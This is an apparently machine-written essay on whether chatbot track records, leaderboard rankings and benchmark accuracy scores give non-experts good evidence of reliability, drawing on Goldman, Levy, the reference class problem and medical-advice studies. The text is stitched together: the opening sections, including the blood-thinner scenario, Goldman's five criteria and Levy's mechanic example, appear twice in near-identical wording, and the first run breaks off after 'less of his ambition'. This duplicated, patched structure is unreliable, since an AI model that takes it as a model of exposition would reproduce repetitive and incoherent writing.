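# Track records and benchmark scores as evidence of AI reliability for non-experts

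## Judging a source by its record

A person who cannot judge an answer on its merits can still judge its source, often by looking at how the source has done before. People choose surgeons and plumbers this way, and since late 2022 many have judged chatbots, which answer typed questions in ordinary prose, this way too. A record is any set of a system's past answers together with some verdict on them, whether from an examiner, a crowd of voters or a user's own memory. Philosophers were asking how far a record supports trust in human experts well before chatbots existed, and much of their work also applies to chatbots.

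A woman's father has just started on a blood thinner. His knee hurts, and she asks a chatbot whether he can take his usual painkiller with the new tablets. The reply is clear and specific, but she is not a pharmacist and cannot tell whether it is right. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reported that chatbots tend to give inaccurate and inconsistent information to people who seek medical advice. The surgery is closed until Monday, so she has three things to go on. She has seen a published accuracy score, similar to the one in Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, which put chatbots at nearly 76% on everyday health questions. She knows that her chatbot is second in a public ranking. And she has used it for eight months, for recipes, letters and a quarrel with her landlord, without catching it in a mistake.

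The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large collections of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It builds whole answers by repeating the prediction. The woman reaches the model through a chat interface, the website or app, where the provider adds its own instructions, tools such as web search, and routing that decides which model handles which question. Developers and most testers instead use the API, a programming interface for sending questions to a model from their own software. Accuracy scores often come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by a score. The woman fears a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that reads just like a true one. Some publishers report a hallucination rate, which is how often a model produces such statements, though their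 definitions differ.

She wants to know the chatbot's reliability, which is the share of its answers to a stated kind of question, under stated conditions, that are right. The philosopher P.D. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that it makes no sense to give chatbots a single percentage of true outputs, because the rate varies with the product, the date, the topic and the wording of the question. His objection is a good one, but it applies only to percentages given without their conditions.

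### Goldman's novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the standard treatment of the woman's problem in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, has no usable opinions of her own in their field, and must decide which of them to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, but Goldman thought that evidence about the speaker could improve on blind trust. For example, someone dozing in a parked car has some reason to believe a stranger who describes the passing traffic. She loses that reason when she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold, even though she has learned only about him and nothing about the traffic.

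Goldman listed five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Arguments are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of what an expert says in an argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true, so she ends up judging the expert's performance, which coaching can improve. The problem is worse with chatbots because, while people who write like physicists tend to know some physics, as Magnus observes, a language model has learned the style of expert prose whether or not the content is right.

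Agreement has a different weakness, which is that a second opinion may give a novice no new evidence. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that this happens when the second expert is exactly as likely to repeat the first one's claim if it is false as if it is true. The second opinion then multiplies both halves of the likelihood ratio (the chance of hearing this testimony if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false) by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change. Magnus similarly concludes that a user who consults several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better off than if she had asked once.

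Goldman wrote that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". This is partly because a record is direct evidence of how often a source gets the relevant kind of question right. Other kinds of evidence also depend on track records, since a credential is worth something if the people who award it know their subject, and agreement counts only if the people who agree are somewhat reliable. Once a novice has verified a few experts by their results, she can reasonably trust the people they train and the colleagues they vouch for.

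A record is useful only if someone can mark it, and a novice, by definition, cannot mark answers in the field. Goldman replies that a claim is esoteric only relative to a particular time. In his example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day itself anyone standing in a Santa Fe street will be able to see. A novice who finds that the same person repeatedly makes correct predictions of this sort can infer that the person has some special knowledge, without acquiring any of it herself.

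Repairs can be judged the same way. A layperson who doesn't know how to fix a broken air conditioner can still tell afterwards whether the room is cool. Luck is a poor explanation for repeated success because these questions have so many possible answers. A doctor who prescribes a drug that works, for example, has chosen it from tens of thousands. The eclipse and the cool room provide what testers call ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the source being judged.

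Goldman conceded that a novice will only occasionally know the track records of the experts in front of her; a juror cannot leave the courtroom to collect them. The woman with the chatbot can easily find scores for AI models online, but she is worse placed in another respect. Goldman's novice needs a reason to prefer one of two experts, while the chatbot user needs to know how often her single source is right. If it ranks second on a leaderboard, she learns only that someone scored it above the model in third place.

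A non-expert can judge a chatbot by its record without first settling whether it can be an expert. She can judge a thermometer the same way, even though it has no beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether AI can be an expert. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) distinguishes accounts on which an epistemic authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons from accounts on which it need only be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions.

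### Does it take an expert to read a record?

The most serious objection to Goldman comes from Neil Levy's paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024). Levy accepts that Goldman's five criteria are the right ones and that people already use them. But he denies that a novice can use them to make her trust better justified than it was before, because applying them well requires the expertise she lacks.

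Levy's example for track records is a car mechanic. If new brake pads work well, that is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. The customer could compare notes with friends, but their cars do different mileage on different roads, and a proper comparison would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. Track records are even harder to judge when experts themselves dispute what counts as success. Economists and epidemiologists still argue over what lockdowns did during the Covid pandemic, and a layperson who decides which side has the better record is passing judgement in a field that is not hers. Levy compares this to what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, when experts pronounce on subjects outside their competence. He adds that when a record is easy to judge, people have generally judged it already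 and the dispute is over.

The distinction between repair and advice applies to chatbots. It is easy to tell whether a recipe works, but if the father takes the painkiller and feels fine on Sunday, his daughter has learned very little about whether the advice was sound. Levy mentions ChatGPT as a case where success is easy to see because, he says, it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all when it breaks down. But the daughter should worry about fluent, sensible-looking answers that are false, which are not breakdowns in that sense.

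How much of Goldman's position survives? Rather a lot, I would be inclined to say of his examples, and less of his ambition.

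## Judging a source by its record

A person who cannot judge an answer on its merits can still judge its source, often by looking at how the source has done before. People choose surgeons and plumbers this way, and since late 2022 many have done the same with chatbots, services that answer typed questions in ordinary prose. A record is any set of a system's past answers together with some verdict on them, whether from an examiner, a crowd of voters or a user's own memory. Well before chatbots existed, philosophers were asking how far a record supports trust in human experts, and much of what they worked out also applies to chatbots.

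Suppose a woman's father has just started on a blood thinner. His knee hurts, and she asks a chatbot whether he can take his usual painkiller with the new tablets. The reply is clear and specific, but she is not a pharmacist and cannot tell whether it is right, and the surgery does not open until Monday. She has three things to go on. She has seen a published accuracy score, like the one in Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, which put chatbots at nearly 76% on everyday health questions. Her chatbot is second in a public ranking. She has also used it for eight months, for recipes, letters and a quarrel with her landlord, without catching it in a mistake. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reported that chatbots tend to give inaccurate and inconsistent information to people who seek medical advice from them.

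The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large collections of text to predict which word is likely to come next and builds answers by repeating that prediction. The woman uses the model through a chat interface, the website or app, where the provider adds instructions, tools such as web search, and routing that decides which model handles each question. Developers and most testers instead use the API, a programming interface for sending questions to a model from their own software. Accuracy scores often come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by a score. The woman fears a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that reads just like a true one. Some publishers offer a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model produces such statements, though their definitions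 differ.

She would like to know the chatbot's reliability, meaning the share of its answers that are right for a stated kind of question under stated conditions. The philosopher P.D. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that it makes no sense to give chatbots a single percentage of true outputs, because the rate varies with the product, the date, the topic and the wording of the question. That is a good objection to a bare percentage, but not to one given with its conditions.

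### The novice and the expert

The standard treatment of the woman's problem is *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001). He imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, has no usable opinions of her own in their field, and must decide which of them to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, but Goldman thought that evidence about the speaker could make it less so. For example, someone resting in a parked car with her eyes shut has some reason to believe a stranger who describes the passing traffic, but she loses that reason if she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold.

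Goldman listed five sources of such evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The arguments are of limited help because most of what an expert says in them is esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. She ends up judging the delivery instead, and a witness can be coached to deliver an argument well. This problem is worse with chatbots. Magnus observes that people who write like physicists tend to know some physics, but a language model has learned the style of expert prose and can use it whether or not the content is right.

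A second expert's agreement gives a novice no further evidence if that expert is exactly as likely to repeat the first one's claim when it is false as when it is true. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the testimony if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. The second opinion multiplies both chances by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change. Magnus similarly concludes that a user who consults several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better off than if she had asked once.

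Goldman wrote that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". A record is direct evidence of how often a source gets the relevant kind of question right. Other kinds of evidence also depend on track records. A credential is worth something if the people who award it know their subject, and agreement among many people counts only if they are somewhat reliable. Once a novice has verified a few experts by their results, she can reasonably extend trust to the people they train and the colleagues they vouch for.

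Someone has to mark the record, and a novice by definition cannot mark answers in the field. Goldman replies that a claim is esoteric only relative to a position, and positions change with time. In his example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in a Santa Fe street on that day will be able to see. A novice who finds that the same person repeatedly gets such predictions right can infer that the person has some special knowledge, without acquiring any of it herself.

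Laypeople can judge repairs in the same way. Someone who does not know how to fix a broken air conditioner can still tell afterwards that the room is cool. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck, because the questions have so many possible answers. A doctor who prescribes a drug that works, for example, has picked it from tens of thousands. The eclipse and the cool room provide ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the source being judged.

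Goldman conceded that a novice will only occasionally know the track records of the experts in front of her. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to collect them. Someone using a chatbot can easily look up scores for AI models, but she needs more from them than a novice choosing between two experts does. She has a single source and needs to know how often it is right, not just whether it is better than another. Second place on a leaderboard shows only that the model scored above the one in third.

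A non-expert can judge a chatbot by its record without settling whether it can be an expert, a question on which philosophers disagree. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) distinguishes accounts on which an epistemic authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons from accounts on which it need only be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. The chatbot's record can be checked either way, just as a thermometer's past readings can be checked even though it has no beliefs.

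### Does it take an expert to read a record?

Neil Levy raises the most serious objection in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024). He accepts that the five criteria are good and that people already use them. But he denies that a novice can use them to make her trust better justified than it was before, because applying them well takes the expertise she lacks.

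Levy's example for track records is a car mechanic. If new brake pads work well, that is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. The customer could compare notes with friends, but their cars have different drivers and cover different roads. A proper comparison would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. In public controversies, even the experts dispute what counts as success. Economists, for example, accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect costs of Covid lockdowns. A layperson who decides which side has the better record is making a judgement in a field that is not her own. Levy compares this to epistemic trespassing, in which experts make judgements outside their competence. He adds that when a record is easy to assess, people have usually assessed it already and the dispute is over.

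The difference between repair and advice also applies to chatbots. The daughter can tell whether a chatbot's recipe works by cooking it. But if her father takes the painkiller and feels fine on Sunday, she has learned very little about whether the advice was sound. Levy mentions ChatGPT as a case where success is easy to observe, since a breakdown produces obvious nonsense or no output. However, a false answer can be fluent and look sensible, so it isn't a breakdown in that sense, and this is the kind of failure the daughter should worry about.

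The objection is strongest where experts have a standing dispute, but most questions people ask a chatbot don't involve one. The daughter can't mark the system's answers herself, but a pharmacist can look up whether two drugs mix, and she can use the result. Levy would say that she is then merely extending her trust from the pharmacist who marked the answers to the system that gave them. That is correct, and he grants that extending trust in this way has some epistemic value. But she has no more reason to trust a score than she has to trust whoever did the marking. Levy proposes institutional mechanisms to bring the signs of trustworthiness into line with actual reliability, as trade associations and stock exchanges did for commerce once buyers no longer knew sellers personally. Independent testing of AI models looks like an obvious candidate for such a mechanism.

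Telling people to ignore records would be pointless anyway. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) draws on the psychologist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages, which found that they give weight to a source's past performance. *Non experts* also criticizes the literature after Goldman for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased, when real novices systematically depart from that ideal.

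Two simulations give mixed evidence on whether a community can learn whom to trust from results alone. In *The emergent basis of expert trust*, artificial agents working from real human probability judgements gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them, and came to defer to good performers, though not blindly. They could do this only because they had information about performance, which Levy thinks novices often lack. In Huang's *Track Records*, simulated scientists each tossed the same biased coin to estimate its bias, and everyone could see how accurate everyone else's predictions had been. When the scientists also moved their own beliefs towards those of the top performers, the community settled too early on the opinions of a few, and became less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts. That result concerns scientists who pool their beliefs, so it does not transfer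 directly to a person reading a score, but it does show that perfectly accurate scores, visible to everyone, are not enough by themselves for a community to learn whom to trust.

### The argument from a record

When the daughter moves from "it has usually been right" to "it is probably right this time", she makes an inference with four premises.

1. Whoever marked the past answers marked them correctly.
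2. The record on show is the whole record.
3. The system that earned the record is the system that will answer.
4. The new question is of the same kind as the questions in the record.

*Conclusion:* the next answer is about as likely to be right as the answers in the record were.

If *k* of *n* past answers were right, the chance that the next one is right is roughly *k/n*, and this estimate is more precise when *n* is larger. With 76 right out of 100, the usual 95% margin for chance runs from about 68% to 84%. With 19 right out of 25, the same share, it runs from about 59% to 93%. These margins assume that all four premises are true. Even then, the estimate applies to answers of a given kind as a group. At 76%, about one answer in four is wrong, and the daughter cannot tell from the record whether hers is one of them.

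The premises can fail separately. A failure takes away her reason for using the number, but it does not show that the next answer is wrong. Her eight months of use give only weak support for the first premise, since she seldom found out whether the chatbot had been right. Money can undermine the second. Goldman, writing about experts' interests, cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader who saw only the second group would have a badly lopsided record, even if every report were accurate. Selection can also work against a source. Huang notes that a top scientist who takes on only very difficult questions may have a worse record than her ability deserves.

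The third premise hardly needs stating when the source is a human expert, but the fourth always needs stating, because it is rarely clear which group of past questions a new one belongs with (philosophers call this the reference class problem). *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* finds a related problem with human experts: authority has a finer-grained scope than expertise, so a layperson who has correctly identified an expert may still not know which questions to trust that expert on.

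All of these premises are less reliable for AI systems than for people. A chatbot's errors sound as confident as its correct answers, so a marker who doesn't know the subject will miss mistakes that a human bluffer might have given away. A developer can test a model privately many times and publish only the scores it likes, but a mechanic can't keep customers from talking about bad repairs. A provider can also retrain or replace the model behind a product name between conversations, while a human expert is still the same person next week. And people who know one topic tend to know related ones, but a chatbot's success on one topic can be a poor guide to its performance on a closely related one.

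Magnus gives a 2023 example of the last problem. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and its answers could be pretty good. He then asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers. In one reply, it wrongly said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Magnus points out that it would be a coincidence if an ordinary source stopped being reliable exactly where the questioner's knowledge ended, so people feel safe testing a source on what they know and trusting it on the rest. Newer models may well get this thesis right, but each one still needs to be checked for whether its reliability ends where the questioner's knowledge does.

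A source's record can be a very poor guide to its next answer. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reported that models with benchmark scores over 80% sometimes had results below 20% with users. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg, quoted in the article, thought it somewhat misleading to say that the models did much better "alone", since people with expertise and experience of language models had probably written those queries. If she is right, the high scores came from questions unlike those a non-expert would ask.

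## Which questions a record speaks to

A chatbot's record is evidence about a new question only if that question is of the same kind as the ones someone has already marked, but every question is of many kinds at once. Suppose a daughter asks about her father's blood thinner, which doctors rarely prescribe. Her question is about medicine, pharmacology and a rare drug, and it is in a layperson's words. A chatbot may do well on some of these kinds of question and badly on others.

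Even without the Penn State and heise online figures, published accuracy results that could apply to her question range from 50% to over 97%. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* checked answers to patients' questions about 20 cancer drugs and found a mean accuracy of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, includes an older study in which ChatGPT answered 50% of drug-information questions correctly.

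The kind of question probably explains some of the spread in these studies' results, but it can't explain all of it, because the studies also used different chatbots and marking methods. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* describes a test of all three on the same set of drug questions. ChatGPT's answers were fully correct on general product information and adverse effects, but all three chatbots did poorly on medicines for children and on herbal supplements.

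### One question, several success rates

A reference class is the group of cases whose success rate someone applies to a new case. The reference class problem arises when a case belongs to several such groups, their rates differ, and the data don't determine which rate to use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects versions of rival theories of probability as well as those that define probability as frequency.

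*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a crowd at a rodeo. Overall, 99% got in without paying, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. What is the chance that he didn't pay? The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the most specific class with reliable data. Here the most specific class contains only Alfred, and the rates for scouts and Canadians give conflicting answers.

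The daughter could easily be in the same position. A tester might have one success rate for questions about rare drugs and another for questions in lay wording, but no marked questions about rare drugs in lay wording. A narrower class also has fewer marked questions. The test of three chatbots had about four questions in each category, and a system that is right only half the time will get all four right about one time in sixteen. The success rate for a narrow class is therefore likely to fit her question better than the rate for a broad class, but it is also more likely to be the result of luck.

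Epistemologists call a closely related problem the generality problem. It is an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Goldman pioneered the theory, and PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, traces the earliest statement of the problem to his 1979 work. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Her act of looking happens once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only a type of process has one, and her act belongs to endlessly many types, such as forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. People are generally bad at the last of these, but it includes Smith's act because the window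 pane is a solid obstruction, even though she can see through it.

Conee and Feldman insist that a solution must be principled. Someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, but works out what makes a horse suitable only after seeing the winners, has explained nothing. A chatbot's defender makes the same mistake if he decides after each wrong answer that the score didn't cover that kind of question. Anyone who relies on a score has to decide which kinds of questions it covers before seeing whether the answer is right.

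Everyday categories are often too broad for a track record to show how reliable a particular answer is. You can tell from a hasty glance that there is a tree in the backyard but not how many leaves it has, so knowing how reliable hasty glances are in general helps little. "Medical question" is too broad in the same way. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, proposes judging the reliability of human thinking by types defined by detailed procedures and the psychological variables that affect them. These types are far removed from everyday categories. If something similar is true of language models, the classes that best predict their errors may have no ordinary names.

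Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". The daughter doesn't need one, because she isn't trying to say what justifies a belief. She only needs a class whose success rate is close to the rate for questions like hers. If several plausible classes had similar rates, she could use any of them.

### How a score of 90% becomes 75%

A test score is an average. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) write it as the sum, over all questions *x*, of *p(x)* × *t(x)*. The term *p(x)* is question *x*'s share of the test, and *t(x)* is 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 otherwise.

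A system's average score can be far from its chance of answering a particular question correctly. Two systems could each score 75% on a test that asks every question many times. The first gets each question right three times out of four, while the second always gets three quarters of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong. A user who asked the first system five times and took the majority answer would be right about 90% of the time if the attempts were independent. Asking the second system again would change nothing. Roth and Tolbert point out more generally that finite data provide averages over groups, never the probability for an individual case.

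The average also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a system is right on 96% of common questions and 66% of obscure ones. If 80% of a test's questions are common, the system scores 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 66 = 90%. For a user whose questions are 70% obscure, it is right 0.3 × 96 + 0.7 × 66 = 75% of the time. She gets wrong answers 25% of the time, two and a half times as often as the 10% the score suggests, even though the system is the same and the test was marked correctly.

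The 15-point drop is the gap between the two success rates (30 points) multiplied by the difference in the share of obscure questions (70% minus 20%, or one half). Her average is 75%, but if she can tell that a particular question is obscure, the figure to use is 66%.

A different mix can even reverse a ranking. Call the invented system A, and compare it with a system B that is slightly worse on common questions and much better on obscure ones:

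| | Common questions | Obscure questions | Test, 20% obscure | User, 70% obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 96% | 66% | 90% | 75% |
| System B | 90% | 84% | 88.8% | 85.8% |

System A wins on the test, but this user would be better off with B.

A model may recall facts about popular topics more reliably than facts about obscure ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. It then asked the model four questions about each stored fact, several times over, and counted the fact as recalled only if the model answered each of the four correctly most of the time. Google's Gemini-3-Pro recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read pages and 63.3% of those from the least-read. When the model could reason before answering,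 the figures rose to about 96% and 83%, so the size of the gap depends on the model's settings as well as the questions.

Test makers choose the mix of questions, and they don't always mean it to resemble what people ask. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge in several languages, eight models averaged 54.7 on easy and medium items and 38.9 on hard ones. The paper describes the hard items as stress tests and makes no claim about how often such questions come up in practice. The same models would have scored lower on a version with more hard items.

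### What people ask about

A user's mix of questions is likely to be harder than she thinks, because people ask about what they don't know. The daughter, for example, didn't ask what a painkiller is for. People bring a chatbot the questions they couldn't answer from common knowledge, the leaflet in the box or a helpful neighbour. These questions still feel ordinary to them because they came up during an ordinary day.

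Obscure subjects can together draw more interest than famous ones. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, ranked rivers, natural disasters and car models by how often people viewed their English Wikipedia pages in 2024. A third of the river views went to 81 rivers, including the Yangtze and the Rio Grande, and the rest went to some 40,000 less famous rivers. If people's questions to chatbots follow a similar pattern, a test about famous rivers would miss most of what people ask about rivers.

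The same researchers had GPT-5 write about a sample of these subjects, and used a program to check each factual statement against Wikipedia. Depending on the topic, the program found support for 74% to 88% of the statements about the best-known subjects and 50% to 63% of those about the least-known. Some of that difference may come from the checking, since a minor river's short Wikipedia page may leave out a true statement about it. When the program could also use Wikipedia search results, the difference shrank by almost half, though mainly because the scores for the best-known subjects fell.

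Obscure questions are hard to include in a test because someone has to know the answers. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia of about a million articles that the model GPT-5-mini wrote. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 433 were on subjects missing from Wikipedia. The researchers found usable web evidence for 311 of these. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims in those articles and contradicted 0.6%, while the other 41.8% could not be verified either way. The small share of contradicted claims is a reason not to assume that obscure answers are mostly wrong. But a test maker who needs an answer key will tend to leave such subjects out, and the score will then cover only better-documented ones.

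Patients' questions also tend to give the model less information than exam questions do. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes advanced medical questions as long, technical and containing everything needed for one right answer, and patients' questions as short, open-ended and often lacking crucial context. The daughter may not think to mention her father's dose or the ulcer he had ten years ago.

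Some users ask a mix of questions that is easier than the test's. For example, the score may come from a hard exam while the user mostly asks the chatbot to tidy up emails. A question can also be new to the user without being obscure, since much may have been written about it. If the father's blood thinner were a common one, his daughter's question might belong with the common questions even though she didn't know the answer.

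### When a score carries over

If a new question is effectively a random draw from the tested ones, the chance of a right answer equals the average score. Real users don't choose their questions at random, but the score still applies if the new question doesn't differ from the tested ones in a way that changes the success rate. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted reference classes that nobody could divide further into groups with different rates. Roth and Tolbert note that no finite amount of data can verify that a class meets this standard, because the standard covers every possible division. But a user can look for obvious differences, such as a rare drug or a patient who is a child, and stop relying on the overall score when she finds one.

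Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the source's wording with more natural rewordings and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. Reversing a question did make a difference. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts with the original questions and 74% with the reversed ones. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the problem.

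A test may not have included the user's kind of question. It might have covered only adults, for example, while she wants to know about a dose for a child. She then has no success rate for that class of question, and a good overall score doesn't make the answer reliable just because her question is easy. A person usually knows the basics even of an unfamiliar subject, but a model may not. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 models on quiz questions across 288 topics and ran a small comparison with people. People's accuracy fell gradually as the questions on a topic got harder. On topics where the models did badly overall, they did about as badly on the easy questions as on the hard ones. These models all had downloadable weights and were much smaller than the largest ones, so the pattern may be weaker in the best chatbots.

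A question may also look easy to a person but be hard for a model, so the user puts it in the wrong class and expects 96% when she should expect 66%. All 30 of Mosolova and Seddah's models gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a township in India, but only 4 correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while models missed them more than 92% of the time.

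Asking the model how hard the question is may not help much. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. The models could pick out the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest had little relation to which ones they could solve.

### Don't all inductions have this problem?

A defender of records can fairly reply that these problems aren't unique to chatbots. Every surgical patient belongs to many groups with different survival rates, yet people still sensibly ask how a surgeon's earlier patients did. If the reference class problem ruled out learning from records, it would also rule out life insurance. The philosopher Michael Bishop has argued that even the generality problem is a problem for everyone, not just reliabilists, though Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity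 of the generality problem*.

The reply is logically correct, but people have far more experience with the problem when the source is human. They have spent their lives learning which kinds of knowledge people tend to have together. Most people would rightly conclude that an accountant who handles company mergers can be trusted with a simple tax return, without noticing that they had chosen a reference class. Vafa and colleagues suggest that people judge language models in much the same way. Their hypothetical example is a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. A user who concludes that it can do all mathematics will give it questions it gets wrong. She might do better with a model that can do only arithmetic, if she recognises its limits and keeps to arithmetic questions.

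People can learn the new patterns. It is already fairly clear, for example, that models do worse on subjects that few people read about. Other patterns may disappear before users can learn them. GPT-5's nine-point disadvantage on reversed questions fell to two points when Calderon and colleagues let the model reason first.

An organisation that checks many answers is in a better position than a single user. Roth and Tolbert show that when two statistical models often make very different predictions about the same population, we can use the cases where they disagree to prove at least one of them wrong and improve it. A hospital that kept and marked thousands of chatbot answers could use this method to compare two ways of predicting the chatbot's errors. The daughter has only one answer, so her choice of reference class remains a matter of judgement.

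## What a benchmark accuracy score measures

Suppose the daughter reads that her chatbot's model scored 92% on a benchmark. To produce that number, someone chose the questions, wrote the accompanying instructions, decided how many tries the model would get, marked the answers and took an average. Any of these choices can move the result by several points, and the reader usually hears about none of them.

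### From questions to a percentage

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is one of the most widely used benchmarks. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), it has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics, with four options for each. Blind guessing would score about 25%. On a test this long, a score of 92% has a 95% margin of error of less than half a percentage point either way. That margin covers only chance, not the effects of the testers' decisions.

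Test makers often want questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't show which models are better. SimpleQA is a benchmark of short factual questions built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that each question needed a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time, and that one of two older OpenAI models had to have hallucinated when answering it. A score of 92% on questions like these is more impressive than 92% on questions that weren't chosen for their difficulty.

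A benchmark score also depends on how the model is told to answer. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave 396 MMLU questions to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. In some runs the model could reply only with a letter from A to D, as several leaderboards require. In others it could write freely, and a program then picked out its answer. GPT-4o did quite well at mathematics when it could write freely, but it scored 48% on high-school mathematics on HELM, a leaderboard that allows only a letter and so gives the model no chance to work through the problem first.

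Other tests give models far more resources. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its instructions, given in full in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, let a model run its own code and use up to a million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) on one problem. That is roughly 750,000 English words, far more than goes into a quick reply in a chat window.

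The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. When OpenAI announced its o3-mini model, it reported two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. Epoch measured 11% in its own test. Epoch suggested in a comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the higher score might come from extra computing, added tools or a majority vote over many attempts, but it didn't know which.

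The number of attempts matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a system has a 70% chance of getting each question right on each independent attempt, testers who ask once will report about 70%. If they ask three times and take the majority verdict, they will report about 78%. If they give a mark when at least one of the three attempts is right, they will report about 97%, and if they require all three to be right, about 34%. All four figures accurately describe the same system, but the 70% is the relevant one for someone who asks once. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticizes benchmarks for often not reporting whether a model can answer the same question correctly every time.

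The last step is the average, which hid GPT-4o's 48% on high-school mathematics inside an overall MMLU score of 84% on the same leaderboard.

### When the answer key is wrong

A score also depends on the answer key, which can contain mistakes. A project called MMLU-Redux checked samples of 100 questions from MMLU's subjects. Chang and colleagues report that 92% to 99% of the sampled questions passed in the five subjects they used, but that the project found many errors in some others, such as virology. If 8% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 92%. The daughter couldn't tell it apart from a system that actually gets 8% of the questions wrong.

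Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a description of a real software problem and changes the code to fix it. Tests that the model can't see then check the result. OpenAI published this set of 500 problems in August 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each one. In February 2026, the company announced that it would stop using the benchmark.

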